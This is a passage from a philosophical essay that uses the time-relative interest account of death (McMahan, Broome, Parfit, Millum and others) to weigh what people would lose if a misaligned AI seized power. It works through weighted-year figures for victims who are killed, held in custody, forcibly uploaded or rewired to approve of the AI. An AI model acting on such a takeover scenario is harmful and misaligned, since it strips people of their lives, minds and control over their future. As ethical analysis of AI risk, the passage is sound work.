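The findings suggest that many people care about their future in roughly the way the formula describes, but they don't show that a future is worth less to someone who feels unconnected to it. McMahan's relations are facts about memory, character and the brain, and a person can be wrong about how strong they are. In the virtual-reality study, seeing a picture changed how the students treated their future selves without giving them new memories or a new character. If feelings set the weights, an AI could reduce what people lose by being killed by first making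 them feel unconnected to their future.

Nulty argues that plans to become a particular kind of person, such as a student's plan to graduate, connect the parts of a life more strongly than a wish to play video games does. He also argues that a death is more of a tragedy when the person had a promising future they cared about. On this view, connection weights would differ greatly between adults of the same age. The standard example gives all adults the same weights, which is a simplification on both Nulty's view and McMahan's.

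### When to measure the interest

Because the weights depend on when we ask, the size of a loss does too. Millum sets out an objection that Broome based on this in his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. A doctor has two patients, a newborn and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now, and there is only enough medicine for one. Today the adult has the stronger interest in being treated. But in thirty years the newborn will be a young adult with most of life ahead, and the other patient will be getting old. It seems that the doctor should treat the adult now but reverse that decision later, given the chance.

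The illustrative weights reproduce the problem. If the adult is the 30-year-old from the standard example, they would lose the years from 60 to 80, which are worth 6.1 to them today. The newborn would lose the years from 30 to 80, which are worth 1.1 today. When the deaths occur, the lost years are worth 15.0 to the adult and 25.9 to the former newborn.

Millum replies that there is a principled time at which to assess the badness of a death. It depends on how the person is related to their future when they die, whenever the cause of death occurred, so the doctor should treat the newborn. This seems right, and it removes the incoherence from Broome's case. It also means that if an AI spares people and then kills them after thirty years in custody, we should measure their loss at the time they are killed. Someone who was a newborn at the takeover would then lose 15.5 weighted years of further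 custody, although on the day of the takeover those years were worth only about 0.6 to them.

The rule is incomplete when a choice affects when someone dies. McMahan considers a day-old infant with a condition that will kill him now unless a doctor saves him, and will kill him at about 35 if the doctor does. At 35 he would have a strong interest in living longer, so the later death would be a far greater misfortune than the earlier one. A doctor who tried only to minimise the misfortune of death would let the infant die. McMahan answers that the infant's present interest favours life, however weakly, and that he will never have a later interest that dying now would have served better. Similarly, an AI that spared a newborn and killed them at 35 would cause a worse death than if it had killed them at once, but the newborn would still be better off if those 35 years were good.

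Millum adds a puzzle about illness. Suppose a newborn can avoid death only by living with a lifelong disability that halves the value of each year. Over 80 years, the loss from the disability equals 40 healthy years. With a multiplier of 0.25, the loss from death is only 20, so death looks better even though the life is worth living. The same arithmetic would put the newborn's loss from custody in the standard example at 32 and the loss from death at 3.0. Millum points out that the larger figure in each pair is calculated from the person's point of view throughout their life, and the smaller one from the infant's. When a choice determines whether the infant lives at all, both figures should be calculated from the infant's point of view. The life with the disability is then worth 10 and death 0, so living is better. This reply works for a single person, though the interests a child develops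 while growing up in custody will also matter in their own right.

Broome's later chapter, *The Badness of Dying Early* (2019), raises a problem for each of two readings of the account. In the first problem, as McMahan reports it, a woman of 90 needs a painful treatment to live to 95. At 95 she will remember her life at 30 well, but not her life at 90. The treatment is therefore against her interest at 90, though at 30 she had reason to make sure that she could not refuse it. McMahan answers that the case is impossible as described, because any memories of being 30 that she has at 95 must also be in her brain at 90. He then builds a better version, in which an atheist converts to Christianity at 90 and will lose his faith by 95.

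Even if some such case works, McMahan accepts the result. He cites Parfit's young Russian socialist, who expects his ideals to fade and so signs away estates he will later inherit. It does not seem irrational for him to act against the interests he will have later. This is a fair defence of the account as a theory of what to care about at a given time, but in making it McMahan concedes Broome's main point, that the account gives no single answer to how much a future is worth to someone over their whole life.

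The other reading has a consistency problem. Suppose we write a life as a list of how good each period is. The life (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1). But someone at the end of the first period may be closely tied to the bad second period and only weakly tied to the good third one. If the connection weights are 1 for the second period and 0.2 for the third, going on living is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 to them. Broome infers that (1) is better than (1, −1, 4), which makes the ranking circular. McMahan replies that the first two comparisons are about how good the lives are, while the last is about what is in someone's interest at one time, so they don't conflict. He is right about the logic, but the example still shows that someone facing a few bad years of custody followed by many good ones could have an interest in dying now, even though living on would make their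 life better as a whole.

Broome also says that, judged from the present, dying in infancy would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that an interest in not having died in infancy can never be frustrated, since anyone who dies in infancy never acquires it. Counting such interests would also create a reason not to use contraception, because people can be just as glad to have been conceived.

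Adding up a person's interests from every time in their life would not solve the problem of when to measure them. The philosopher Richard Chappell shows why in a blog post, *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019). If a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old both die with twenty good years ahead, the 40-year-old has had twice as long to have an interest in those years, but that does not make his death much worse. Chappell suggests counting only the strongest interest the person ever has in an event, which is usually the one they have when it happens. For people killed on the day of the takeover, this gives the same figures as Millum's rule.

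### Whether the earliest deaths are the worst

Ben Bradley defends the life-comparative account in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008), where he argues that death is typically worse the earlier it comes. He also disputes an argument from McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*. McMahan argues that if dying just after coming into existence were a terrible harm, it would be extremely important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds. He concludes that the harm can't be so great, because preventing such lives isn't extremely important.

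Bradley replies that some great harms are not important to prevent. The foetus loses a whole lifetime by dying, but preventing its existence would not give it that lifetime. He compares this with curing someone of a deadly disease. If they die of something else ten years later and so miss a further decade, the cure helped cause that loss, but they have no grounds to complain about the cure.

Millum thinks Bradley wins this exchange but offers a different argument for McMahan's conclusion. Millum argues that if people really believed a foetus loses more by dying than anyone else does, they would demand much more research into preventing miscarriage. The United States recorded about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with about 2.5 million other deaths. Yet the National Institutes of Health, with an annual budget of almost $31 billion, gave about $1.3 billion to its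 institute for child health, which spent only a small fraction of that on preventing miscarriage.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bradley raises the possibility that people think the foetus suffers a great loss, but that the loss matters less because of the foetus's moral status. McKerlie similarly suggests that we may measure an infant's loss in full but not regard a baby as the kind of being whose loss is tragic. Millum objects that we normally judge how much a harm matters from how bad it is for the victim, not the other way round. But low spending on miscarriage is consistent with people thinking either that the loss is small or that it matters less. It is also weak evidence about newborns, whom hospitals go to great lengths to save. Public attitudes therefore do little to settle the choice between 80 and 3.0 for the newborn in a takeover, which depends on whether the argument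 from Division is convincing.

### Campbell's three options

The philosopher Tim Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, asks whether newborns should count for less. His objections apply to any view on which a young adult usually loses more by dying than a newborn does. McMahan's reply, *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, sets out the case they rest on, in which we decide how long two newborns will live:

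| Option | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies in infancy | Dies at 80 |
| Y | Dies at 30 | Dies at 80 |
| Z | Dies at 70 | Dies in infancy |

Three judgements seem plausible. Y is better than X, because it saves Alex from dying in infancy without making Ben worse off. Z is better than Y, because saving Alex at thirty matters more than saving a newborn. X is better than Z, because if only one of two newborns can live, it should be the one who would live longer. These judgements form a circle, and the illustrative weights produce the same one. Alex's first thirty years are worth 2.0, his forty years from the age of thirty are worth 23.3 against 3.0 for Ben's whole life, and Ben's 80 years from birth are worth slightly more than Alex's 70.

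Campbell's first argument is that judgements about what to choose should not form a circle, so we must give up one of them, and the one that favours young adults is the least plausible. The second argument is for people who would rather accept the circle. They still have to choose when all three options are available, and whichever they pick, one of the judgements implies that they should reject it when one of the other two is removed. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that the right choice from a larger set should still be right when some of the other options are removed.

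McMahan rejects both principles for this case. If only Y and Z are possible, Alex will reach thirty whatever we do, and he will then have a strong interest in the next forty years. If X is also possible, Alex might die in infancy, before he has any such interest. McMahan supposes that the early deaths come just after Alex and Ben begin to exist. He thinks saving either of them then would be morally like creating a new person, which we have less reason to do than to give the same benefit to someone with a strong interest in it. So he would choose Z when only Y and Z are available, and Y when all three are. He thinks nobody could reasonably complain about Y, because it gives Ben all he could have and gives Alex thirty years that X would not.

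The reply explains where the circle comes from, but it has a serious drawback, because adding X, which McMahan would not choose anyway, reverses his choice between the other two options. Anyone who considers contraction consistency a basic requirement of rational choice will see this as a reason to reject his account, and McMahan has no independent argument that would persuade them otherwise.

The objection is weaker against the comparison between being killed and living in custody. The circle arises because two of the judgements measure Alex's interest in infancy and the other measures it at thirty. If we measure everyone's interest on the day of the takeover, each outcome has a single total for each person, and ranking outcomes by these totals can't produce a circle. The problem returns when we choose between policies that would change both who dies in the takeover and who dies decades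 later.

### Interests that might never exist

In *Killing and the Time-relative Interest Account* (2011), Nils Holtug objects instead that McMahan's view relies on actualism, the idea that satisfying a future interest matters only if that interest will exist. If an AI kills an infant, the strong interests the child would have had as an adult never exist, so under actualism they don't count against the killing. If the AI lets the infant live, those interests will exist, and satisfying them counts. How much those interests matter would then depend on what the AI decides.

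McMahan denies that he is an actualist and rejects the idea for much the same reason: it tends to justify whatever one happens to do. He distinguishes instead between interests that will exist whatever we choose and interests that depend on the choice, and he allows some of the second kind to count. In one of his cases, a foetus will die painlessly unless doctors give it a treatment that causes a few weeks of moderate suffering. It would then live for some years in a neutral state, followed by many years of happiness. The foetus has almost no present interest in that happiness, but McMahan suspects that most people would think the doctors should treat it. On the version of his view that he prefers, a possible later interest in a benefit does give a reason to provide the benefit, though a weaker one than a present interest would. (Suffering is an exception, and he does not discount the reasons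 to prevent it in this way.)

This answers the charge of actualism, but it makes the account less distinctive. McKerlie had already warned that if a foetus's future interests count as well as its present ones, the results will usually be close to those of the ordinary view, which counts all the good in the foetus's future. The newborn's figure of 3.0 is therefore best read as its present interest in living, leaving out any further reason to let the child grow up and have a good life. This omission makes little difference for the two adults, because most of what they would lose is already part of a strong present interest.

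### A weak interest and the wrongness of killing

None of these figures measures how wrong it would be to kill someone. McMahan gives the example of a person who has at most a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. Even a good day is worth less than 0.003 of a quality-adjusted year, and this one is worth less than that, but killing him painlessly still seems seriously wrong. According to McMahan, killing him is wrong for the same reason that killing people in general is wrong, because it fails to respect an autonomous person with rights. McKerlie points out that, on this view, killing is equally wrong for all self-conscious and competent people. An AI that killed the 80-year-old would therefore do as great a wrong as one that killed the 30-year-old, although it would take only a third as many weighted years.

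McMahan does not extend this protection to newborns. He thinks that beings without self-consciousness lack the status it requires, so the wrongness of killing a very young infant depends mainly on the infant's weak interest in living. Many people will find that unacceptable. McKerlie suggests one way to resist it, using the example of a finished painting whose colours are garish now but will set in three hours, making it beautiful. Destroying the painting now seems wrong because of what it is about to become. McKerlie admits that a foetus is much further from being a self-conscious person than the painting is from being beautiful, and the same is true of a newborn. But if potential can give something value at all, killing a newborn could be a grave wrong even if the newborn itself loses very little.

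## Survivors who are altered, copied or raised in custody

The figures for custody so far assume that the AI leaves people's minds alone. The 30-year-old who keeps 15.5 weighted years has the same brain, memories and opinions just after the takeover as before it, and then changes only as fast as people normally do. But an AI with complete power could copy people's minds and destroy their bodies, or rewire people to approve of it. The youngest survivors would also grow up knowing only custody. Someone would be alive in each of these cases, but how much a person alive at the takeover loses depends on how they are related to whoever lives on.

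### Uploads

An upload is a working copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer. An AI with only a slight wish to keep people might prefer uploads because they need few resources. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, thinks that keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth would take more still.

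Parfit's early work describes a similar process, teletransportation. A scanner destroys a man's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. In one version the scanner does not destroy the man, so he can talk to his replica, but he learns that he will die of a heart attack within days. The replica will live for another forty years, look after the man's children and write the book he had planned. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, holds that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, as he had argued in *Reasons and Persons*, because the replica has all the connections of memory and character that make it rational for the man to care about his own future. Parfit admits that this view is hard to believe and that most people would think the man's prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death.

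On this view, the 30-year-old would keep the same 15.5 weighted years as an upload that they would keep in ordinary custody, if the upload's life were as long and as good. (Parfit's replica has a living brain. An upload does not, so the figure also assumes that the copy is conscious.)

Parfit claims that replication is about as good as ordinary survival, and he accepts the uncomfortable converse that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. When he managed to convince himself of this, he cared less about his own future. Hidalgo, in *You Survive Teletransportation*, also finds no relevant difference between the two, and concludes that we may have little self-interested reason to care about survival in general. Anyone who counts uploads as survivors on these grounds may therefore have to value surviving in a body less too.

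McMahan would say that the upload's life has no value to the 30-year-old. He argues that a replica's beliefs duplicate the original person's beliefs but don't continue them, any more than a pupil's beliefs continue the teacher's. McMahan might care about his replica for various reasons, but none would be like his reasons for caring about his own future.

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan challenges Parfit's view with the case of a soldier facing a suicide mission. The soldier's superiors will make a replica of him and let him choose beforehand which of the two will go. Most people would send the replica without hesitation, though on Parfit's view the choice should make no difference to them. McMahan admits that another case supports Parfit. A Pentagon employee has one minute before a nuclear missile strikes, just long enough to send a scan of herself to a replicating machine in Alaska.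 Most people think it would be better to leave a replica than to die without one. Forced uploading is closer to this second case, since the alternative may be death. But the employee might want a replica to finish her work or comfort her family, so preferring to leave one doesn't show that she would survive as the replica.

Parfit also imagines a surgeon who replaces every cell in his brain with an exact duplicate. The surgeon could replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or could take everything out first and then put all the duplicates in. Parfit can't believe that his survival could depend on the order of the steps. McMahan thinks it could, if the operations are far enough apart. One operation every six months for fifty years would preserve the same brain, but fifty a day for two days probably would not, and with two a day for fifty days there may be no right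 answer. So on McMahan's view, an AI could rebuild people's brains over decades without killing them, but probably not over two days. The replacement parts are still brain tissue, so the example doesn't settle whether anyone could survive a gradual move to a computer.

McMahan does not know how one would argue about this clash of intuitions, and in 2002 he allowed that both views may be defensible, which means 15.5 and 0 may both be defensible figures. He warns against thinking of replication as a gamble, because the person already knows everything that will happen. An upload's sincere report that it had survived would not show which view is right, since it would report the same thing on either view. Someone could average the two figures, weighted by how convincing they find each view, but the result would reflect their doubt about what matters in survival, not a chance of surviving.

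Greenblatt avoids the dispute with a working rule. An upload made without consent counts as a death only if the person would object on reflection, and strongly dislike what happens to them as an upload is enough of an objection. This is a reasonable way to count outcomes that people would consider as bad as death, but it doesn't settle who survives. Someone who gladly agrees to the scan still loses everything if McMahan is right. If Parfit is right, a person whose upload is miserable has survived into a bad life, which calls for a low quality weight. Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all people depends partly on this rule, and McMahan's view would add to the deaths every upload that the rule counts as a survivor.

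### Minds rewired to approve

An AI might instead leave people in their own bodies and change what they think. Greenblatt considers it unlikely that an AI would rewire everyone to approve of it, but counts this among the deaths if people would consider the change as bad as death, or if it made them extremely different people. On the time-relative interest account, how much a person loses from the same change is a matter of degree. The brain survives, so on McMahan's view the person does too. But rewiring removes desires and convictions that would otherwise have lasted and cuts the later person off from plans the earlier one made, which lowers the connection weight of every later year.

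Suppose that rewiring on the day of the takeover halves all the 30-year-old's connection weights:

| Outcome | Weighted years kept | Loss compared with an ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Custody with mind unaltered | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Custody with weights halved | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Killed | 0 | 25.9 |

A rewired person's loss is about halfway between that of living on in custody and that of being killed. If the AI waited twenty years before rewiring someone, those years would keep their full weight and the total would be 12.3. Making people happier would not easily compensate them. Even if rewiring raised the quality of each year from 0.6 to 1, the 30-year-old would keep only 12.9, and it is doubtful that contentment produced this way makes a life that much better.

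McMahan's example of the cure that wipes out a patient's memory and personality helps show how large a change the halving is. The patient is twenty and will live for about five years without the cure or sixty with it. At the assumed 3% a year, the five years are worth 4.6, and the sixty would be worth 27.8 to someone whose mind stayed intact. A patient who refuses the cure must therefore think it reduces the connection weights to less than about a sixth of their usual level. Halving them is a much milder change, in which people might keep their memories and much of their character. A single new conviction might reduce the weights even less. McMahan considers the argument that even a religious conversion weakens the basis for self-interested concern only slightly.

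The same argument suggests that the weights miss part of what is bad about rewiring. In McMahan's example, a Christian convert dreads becoming an atheist again because the atheist will be so closely related to him. He would have less to dread if the atheist were a stranger. Many people would feel the same dread about becoming devoted to the AI that killed their friends. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes an intellectual who signs a document refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia, although she knows she might be contented in that state. McMahan thinks it need not be irrational for her to act against the interest she will have later. Someone could likewise prefer death to contented devotion, even though the formula gives the altered life a value of 7.8.

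None of this would justify treating altered people as if they mattered half as much. For McMahan, a person's reason to care about their own future depends on how they are related to it, while other people's reasons to care about them depend mainly on what they are like in themselves. He argues that the future suffering of a patient with Alzheimer's disease should matter as much to a disinterested outsider as her present suffering. The same would apply to the later suffering of someone whose mind an AI had altered.

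### Pain after the connections have gone

If an AI erased a person's mind completely, a single connection weight of zero would make fifty years of torture and fifty years of bliss afterwards equally unimportant to that person beforehand, and no different from death. McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* gives a version of a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a forty-hour process replaces all of a woman's memories, values and character traits with new ones, while she remains conscious throughout. It seems rational for her to fear torture that will follow the process, which is a reason to reject the view that what happens afterwards is unimportant to her.

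The woman keeps her brain but none of its contents, which is almost the reverse of uploading, where the upload has the person's memories and character but not their brain. On Parfit's view, what matters survives in the upload and not in the woman. McMahan thinks nothing that matters survives in the upload. He thinks a little survives in the woman, enough to make her fear extreme pain soon afterwards but hardly enough to give her a stake in distant benefits. He suggests that concern about suffering may depend less on psychological ties than concern about other parts of well-being does.

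This would require separate weights for good and bad years. Suppose an AI erased the 30-year-old's mind and put the body through a year of torment, at quality −1, before 49 years of ordinary custody. If pain in that first year had a weight of 0.5, the torment would count for about −0.5. If the erasure reduced the weights of the good years to a fiftieth of their usual level, all 49 would add only 0.3. The 30-year-old would have reason to prefer being killed, even though the years ahead would contain far more good than bad. Both weights are guesses, but any large enough difference between them gives this result.

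Others deciding whether to let the altered person live might judge differently. When discussing foetuses, McMahan allows that a later benefit can compensate for suffering even when that benefit alone is no reason to keep someone alive.

The intuition about torture may also be less reliable than it feels. In discussing the last stage of dementia, McMahan points out that people may fear for the patient only because they assume that the patient will still be the same person and that identity is what matters. Parfit rejected the second assumption. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) revisits Williams's argument to resist McMahan's claim that physical continuity is part of what matters. If the paper is right, the case for fearing the torture is weaker, and so is McMahan's case for counting an upload as a death.

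### Growing up in custody

A newborn has so little mental life that an AI would have almost nothing to rewire. Custody would instead shape the child's mind from the beginning, and McMahan's work on injuries before birth suggests that this could affect whether the child ever has reason to regret being raised that way.

McMahan's main example is a pregnant woman who refuses to take folic acid and has daily saunas, knowing that both increase the risk of spina bifida, a condition in which part of the spine protrudes through the baby's back. Her daughter is born with a serious case. Had the mother acted differently, the same child would have been born without it. The daughter needs special treatment from birth, and as a result she meets different people, takes up different work, marries a different man and has different children than she would have if healthy. The healthier life would have lacked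 most of what she cares about, and her character would have been so different that she might think, as he puts it, "That would not have been me!"

McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. A person can rationally prefer her actual life to a better one she could have had, and the daughter may never have a self-interested reason to regret her condition. McMahan once thought that injuring a foetus was wrong because it frustrated the strong interests of the adult it would become. He now thinks this explanation fails in many cases, because the adult's interests develop within the life she actually has.

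On the life-comparative account, a newborn raised in custody loses 32 quality-adjusted years. But suppose that at thirty the survivor has a partner, two children and a few close friends. Without the takeover, the survivor would probably never have met the partner or the friends, and the children would not exist. The survivor could know that life without the takeover would have been better and still be glad not to have had it. They would also have good reason to be glad that the AI had not killed them.

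The size of this problem depends on the kind of custody. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan distinguishes generic interests, such as the interest in avoiding suffering, from distinctive ones, which concern particular people and projects. A woman who would have become a concert pianist if an injury hadn't impaired her hands may never want to play the piano, so the injury frustrates no such ambition. But she would have an interest in avoiding pain whatever life she led. The problem is greatest when the bad effects come late, after the person has formed attachments. Comfortable custody that left families and friendships intact would fit this description well. Harsh custody would frustrate generic interests from the start, and an AI that kept people apart would leave them few attachments to weigh against the life they had missed.

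McMahan therefore distinguishes two ways in which something can be worse for a person. It can make their life less good as a whole, or it can frustrate interests they have or will have. Custody is worse for the newborn in the first way, but might be hardly worse at all in the second. He still thinks that injuring a foetus is seriously wrong, but he compares it to bringing a less well-off person into existence instead of a different, better-off person. He concedes that this result is awkward. Most people think the injury is worse because it happens to someone who could have had the better life.

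Unlike the newborn, the 30-year-old already has strong interests when the AI takes over. Custody might end their career, separate them from friends or make a long-held plan pointless. Measured by present interests, the 30-year-old loses 10.4 weighted years to custody and the newborn only 1.2, although the newborn loses more on the life-comparative account.

An adult's regret could also fade. McMahan describes a young philosopher who at first regrets missing out on a job in a better department. Later she has a child with a colleague she would not otherwise have met, and becomes glad of the life she has. A survivor who found love in custody might similarly stop regretting the takeover on their own account, though they could still grieve for the people it killed. This would not cancel the original loss. As McMahan notes, people tend to acquire an interest in the past events that led to what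 they now love, even when those events were against their interests at the time.

### Adding up interests from different times

If a person's interests change this much, it is unclear which interests should determine the size of the loss. *The Ethics of Killing* says to judge a prenatal injury by all the present and future interests it affects, but doesn't explain how to combine them. This omission gives rise to Chappell's puzzle about adding them up.

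Adding together the interests a person has at different times would badly distort the comparison between custody and death. Suppose we counted the 30-year-old's interest in a better future once a year from the takeover onwards. Custody frustrates it by 10.4 in the first year, slightly less in the second, and so on for fifty years, for a total of about 327. Someone killed on the day of the takeover has only one interest to count, which death frustrates by 25.9. Custody would come out more than twelve times as bad as death, even though life in custody is worth living. We could also give custody credit for the interests it satisfies, which would put it ahead of death again. But the totals for custody would still depend on how often we counted, and counting monthly would make them about twelve times as large.

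Chappell gives another reason not to add up a person's interests over time. A man who came into existence fully formed a year ago, and now seems to be forty, would have had only a year in which to have interests. Yet his death would be as bad for him as for anyone else of that apparent age with the same prospects. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* raises the related question of whether satisfying a preference counts for more if someone has held it for longer. If it does, an AI could make custody look better by rewiring people early and keeping them alive until decades of approval outweighed their earlier objections.

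Chappell's rule of counting only a person's strongest interest in an event does not change the 30-year-old's figures, because their interest in avoiding either outcome is strongest on the day of the takeover. For the newborn, the rule has the strange result that custody seems about four times as bad as death. A newborn whom the AI kills never has an interest in living stronger than 3.0. If the AI spares the newborn and their connection weights reach adult levels at age five, they would then have 75 years ahead and a stake of 11.9 in living them outside custody.

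This comparison wrongly counts interests that exist in only one of the outcomes. The child has a stake of 11.9 only because the AI spared them, and at five they also have 17.9 weighted years of custody ahead. Chappell's rule works well for comparing harms to someone who will have the relevant interests in either outcome. When one outcome would prevent those interests from ever existing, we should measure both outcomes from the infant's point of view, as in Millum's puzzle about illness. Custody is then better than death by 1.8.

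The Divergent Lives Problem may also reduce the 11.9, if that figure measures the child's interest in the takeover never having happened. It has much less effect on the child's interest in custody ending. A thirty-year-old survivor who grew up in custody and has fifty years ahead could keep their partner, children and friends if custody ended. If the quality of those fifty years rose from 0.6 to 1, they would gain 10.4 weighted years, the same amount that custody took from the person who was thirty on the day of the takeover.

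## Putting a value on life without power

All the custody figures so far assume a quality weight of 0.6. Changing that weight by 0.1 changes the value of custody by 8 quality-adjusted years for the newborn, 5 for the 30-year-old and 1 for the 80-year-old. Nobody has lived under an AI that holds all power, so a better estimate has to draw on theories of what makes a life go well and on people whose situations resemble custody in some respects.

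### Four kinds of power

People in custody could lose power in four senses. Humanity would lose collective control of its future, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Individuals would lose their political voice, meaning their say in public decisions. They might lose the freedom to make everyday choices, such as their work, friends and home. They would also lose security, because nobody could stop the AI from killing or mistreating them later.

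These losses can occur separately. Most people living under a dictator have no political voice, but humanity still has collective control in Bales's sense because a human makes the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki represent humanity's influence as a number from 0 to 1, and note that the number does not determine how people share that influence. An AI could also make every large decision but let people elect a town council.

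Being under someone's power isn't always a loss. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this and benefit from it, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. But people in custody would not have agreed to the AI's power, and they couldn't leave, as players can.

Some of the harm from lost security comes from a shorter expected life, which should be counted in the number of years, not in the quality weight. Suppose the 30-year-old in the standard example has a 1% chance of being killed in each year of custody. The expected value of their fifty years falls from 30 to about 23.6, even though the years they live are no worse. If fear of the AI also makes those years worse, the weight should be lower. But lowering it for the danger too would count the danger twice.

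### What each theory of well-being counts as a loss

According to hedonism, losing power is bad for people only if it makes their experiences worse. A man who never thinks about politics loses nothing when humanity loses control of its future, provided his days feel the same. A political activist might be miserable about it. Losing freedom in daily life would probably harm both of them more, because it would cut them off from people and activities they enjoy.

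A hedonist could give comfortable custody a weight above 1. Bostrom considers a case in which life after a successful launch of superintelligence is twice as good as life now. A misaligned AI might provide some of the same benefits, such as cures for painful diseases. Someone who lives in pain or hunger today could be better off even in fairly modest custody.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they know they got it. An activist who wants humanity to govern itself would therefore lose something even if the AI concealed the takeover from her. Supporters disagree about which desires count. If only desires about one's own life count, a wish for humanity to settle other galaxies is irrelevant, but a wish to vote or to live by the sea still matters.

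According to objective-list theories, some things make a life better even for someone who doesn't want or enjoy them. A comment on *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome*, a Practical Ethics blog post about people with severe paralysis, gives a typical list that includes deep relationships, worthwhile achievements, developing one's talents and experiencing beautiful things. Many philosophers would add autonomy. On such a theory, people in custody could lose a great deal even if they felt perfectly content.

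Achievement is a difficult case. A mathematician in custody might find that the AI had already proved everything she hoped to prove. But a well-behaved AI of the same ability could do that too. Her loss would come from living alongside a much more capable AI, so it counts against custody only if we compare custody with a future without such an AI.

People in comfortable custody could still have most of the goods on these lists, such as loving their children, learning the cello and looking at mountains. A list theorist has good reason to give life in custody a weight below 1, because it takes away autonomy. They would put the weight near 0 only if they thought autonomy mattered more than all the other goods together.

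### Having little power now, and living at another's mercy

Most people already have very little political power. A thirty-year-old woman in a large democracy will almost certainly never cast the deciding vote in a national election, and she has no say in what AI companies build. If a takeover left her home, job and friendships as they were, her daily life would probably get no worse. People who live under governments they can't remove would seem to lose even less.

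This argument is strong for political voice but weak for security. One vote rarely matters, but many votes can remove a government that starts mistreating people. The woman benefits from this even if she doesn't vote. In custody, she and everyone else would lose that protection.

The work of Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), suggests a further loss. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that republicans think defining freedom as the absence of interference misses an important kind of unfreedom, which they call domination. The usual example is an enslaved man whose kind master never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with him, but republicans deny that he is free because he lives at the master's mercy.

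*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test for domination to a superintelligent AI. The test is whether the AI has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with people arbitrarily, even if it never uses that capacity wrongfully. An AI with abilities far beyond its overseers' would have that capacity. People dominated by a human institution can try to reform it. Legislators can change an independent central bank's mandate, for example, and occasionally do. If the domination comes from the gap in ability, there is no institution to reform, and a formal right to overrule the AI would be worth little to people who couldn't use it. The paper adds that Pettit did not design his framework for this case and that extending it would probably take new theory.

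This is a good reply to the claim that people in custody would be no more dominated than they are now, but it doesn't show that their lives would go worse. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that power over others is open to objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination, even when it serves good ends, and that these objections can be answered only if the power is used legitimately and with proper authority. These are moral objections to the exercise of power. An AI could wrong people by ruling them without making their lives worse, much as someone can wrong a friend by reading her diary without making her worse off.

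If two women spend the next fifty years in the same way and with the same feelings, but only one is at the mercy of a kind AI, a hedonist must say that their lives are equally good. But a list theorist can say that the life of the woman under the AI is worse, because not being at another's mercy is good in itself. It seems reasonable to lower the weight for this, but only a little, because many people have lived under rulers they could neither remove nor resist, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives were barely worth living.

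People disagree about how much comfort could make up for the loss of control. Some would accept a future in which AIs received over 99% of the world's income, provided people had a high standard of living and AIs generally treated them well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. This argument supports voluntarily giving control to an AI that cares about people, whereas custody would be involuntary and the AI might care about them only slightly. It still gives some reason to think that losing control need not be terrible in itself, and that much depends on who takes over and why.

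*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) takes the opposite view. It defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, with one's own motivations and without external control, and argues that no reward can adequately compensate for losing it. If this means that no amount of comfort can fully restore the weight, the weight could still be 0.8 or 0.9. If it means that a life without autonomy is not worth living, the weight would be 0 or less. The second reading is much harder to believe, since it implies that people with severe dementia gain nothing from a happy year. People in comfortable custody might also largely keep autonomy as the paper defines it, so the argument supports a low weight mainly for people who are confined or whose daily activities are decided by an AI.

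### Trading years for health

Health researchers often measure quality weights with the time trade-off, a method that asks people how much of their life they would give up to be healthy. *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities*, a study of people with chronic skin diseases, uses a typical version. Participants imagine that they have exactly ten more years to live in their current health, and state the longest time they would sacrifice in order to spend the rest in full health. The weight is

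(10 − years given up) / 10.

Someone who would give up four years therefore has a weight of 0.6.

The weight for custody can be understood in the same way. At 0.6, the 30-year-old would be indifferent between fifty years in custody and thirty years of ordinary life. Someone who would give up only five of the fifty years to be free should use a weight of 0.9, and someone who would give up forty should use 0.2. Many people would probably find it easier to say how many years they would give up than to rate life in custody on a scale from 0 to 1.

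*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) asked 414 patients at four American medical centres how much time in excellent health they would consider equal to a year in their current health. The average answer was 9.7 months, which gives a year in their current health a weight of 0.81. Only about 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would have given up at most one month of the year for excellent health. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to the whole year in their current health. A year later, the surviving patients were slightly less willing to trade time than before.

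The patients were seriously unwell. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that 21% were in pain at least half of the time. But the sample left out some of the people who might have given the lowest answers, because the researchers excluded hospice and psychiatric admissions and could interview only people who understood the question.

Other studies have found somewhat lower averages. *Health values of the seriously ill* covers 1,438 patients at five centres. Each had at least one of nine diseases, and about half were expected to die within six months. In *Trading years for perfect health*, Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010) analysed answers from a national sample of older Americans. On average, they considered ten years in imperfect health equal to 6.86 years in perfect health.

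| Source | Who answered | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tsevat and colleagues | 414 hospital patients aged 80 or over | 0.81 |
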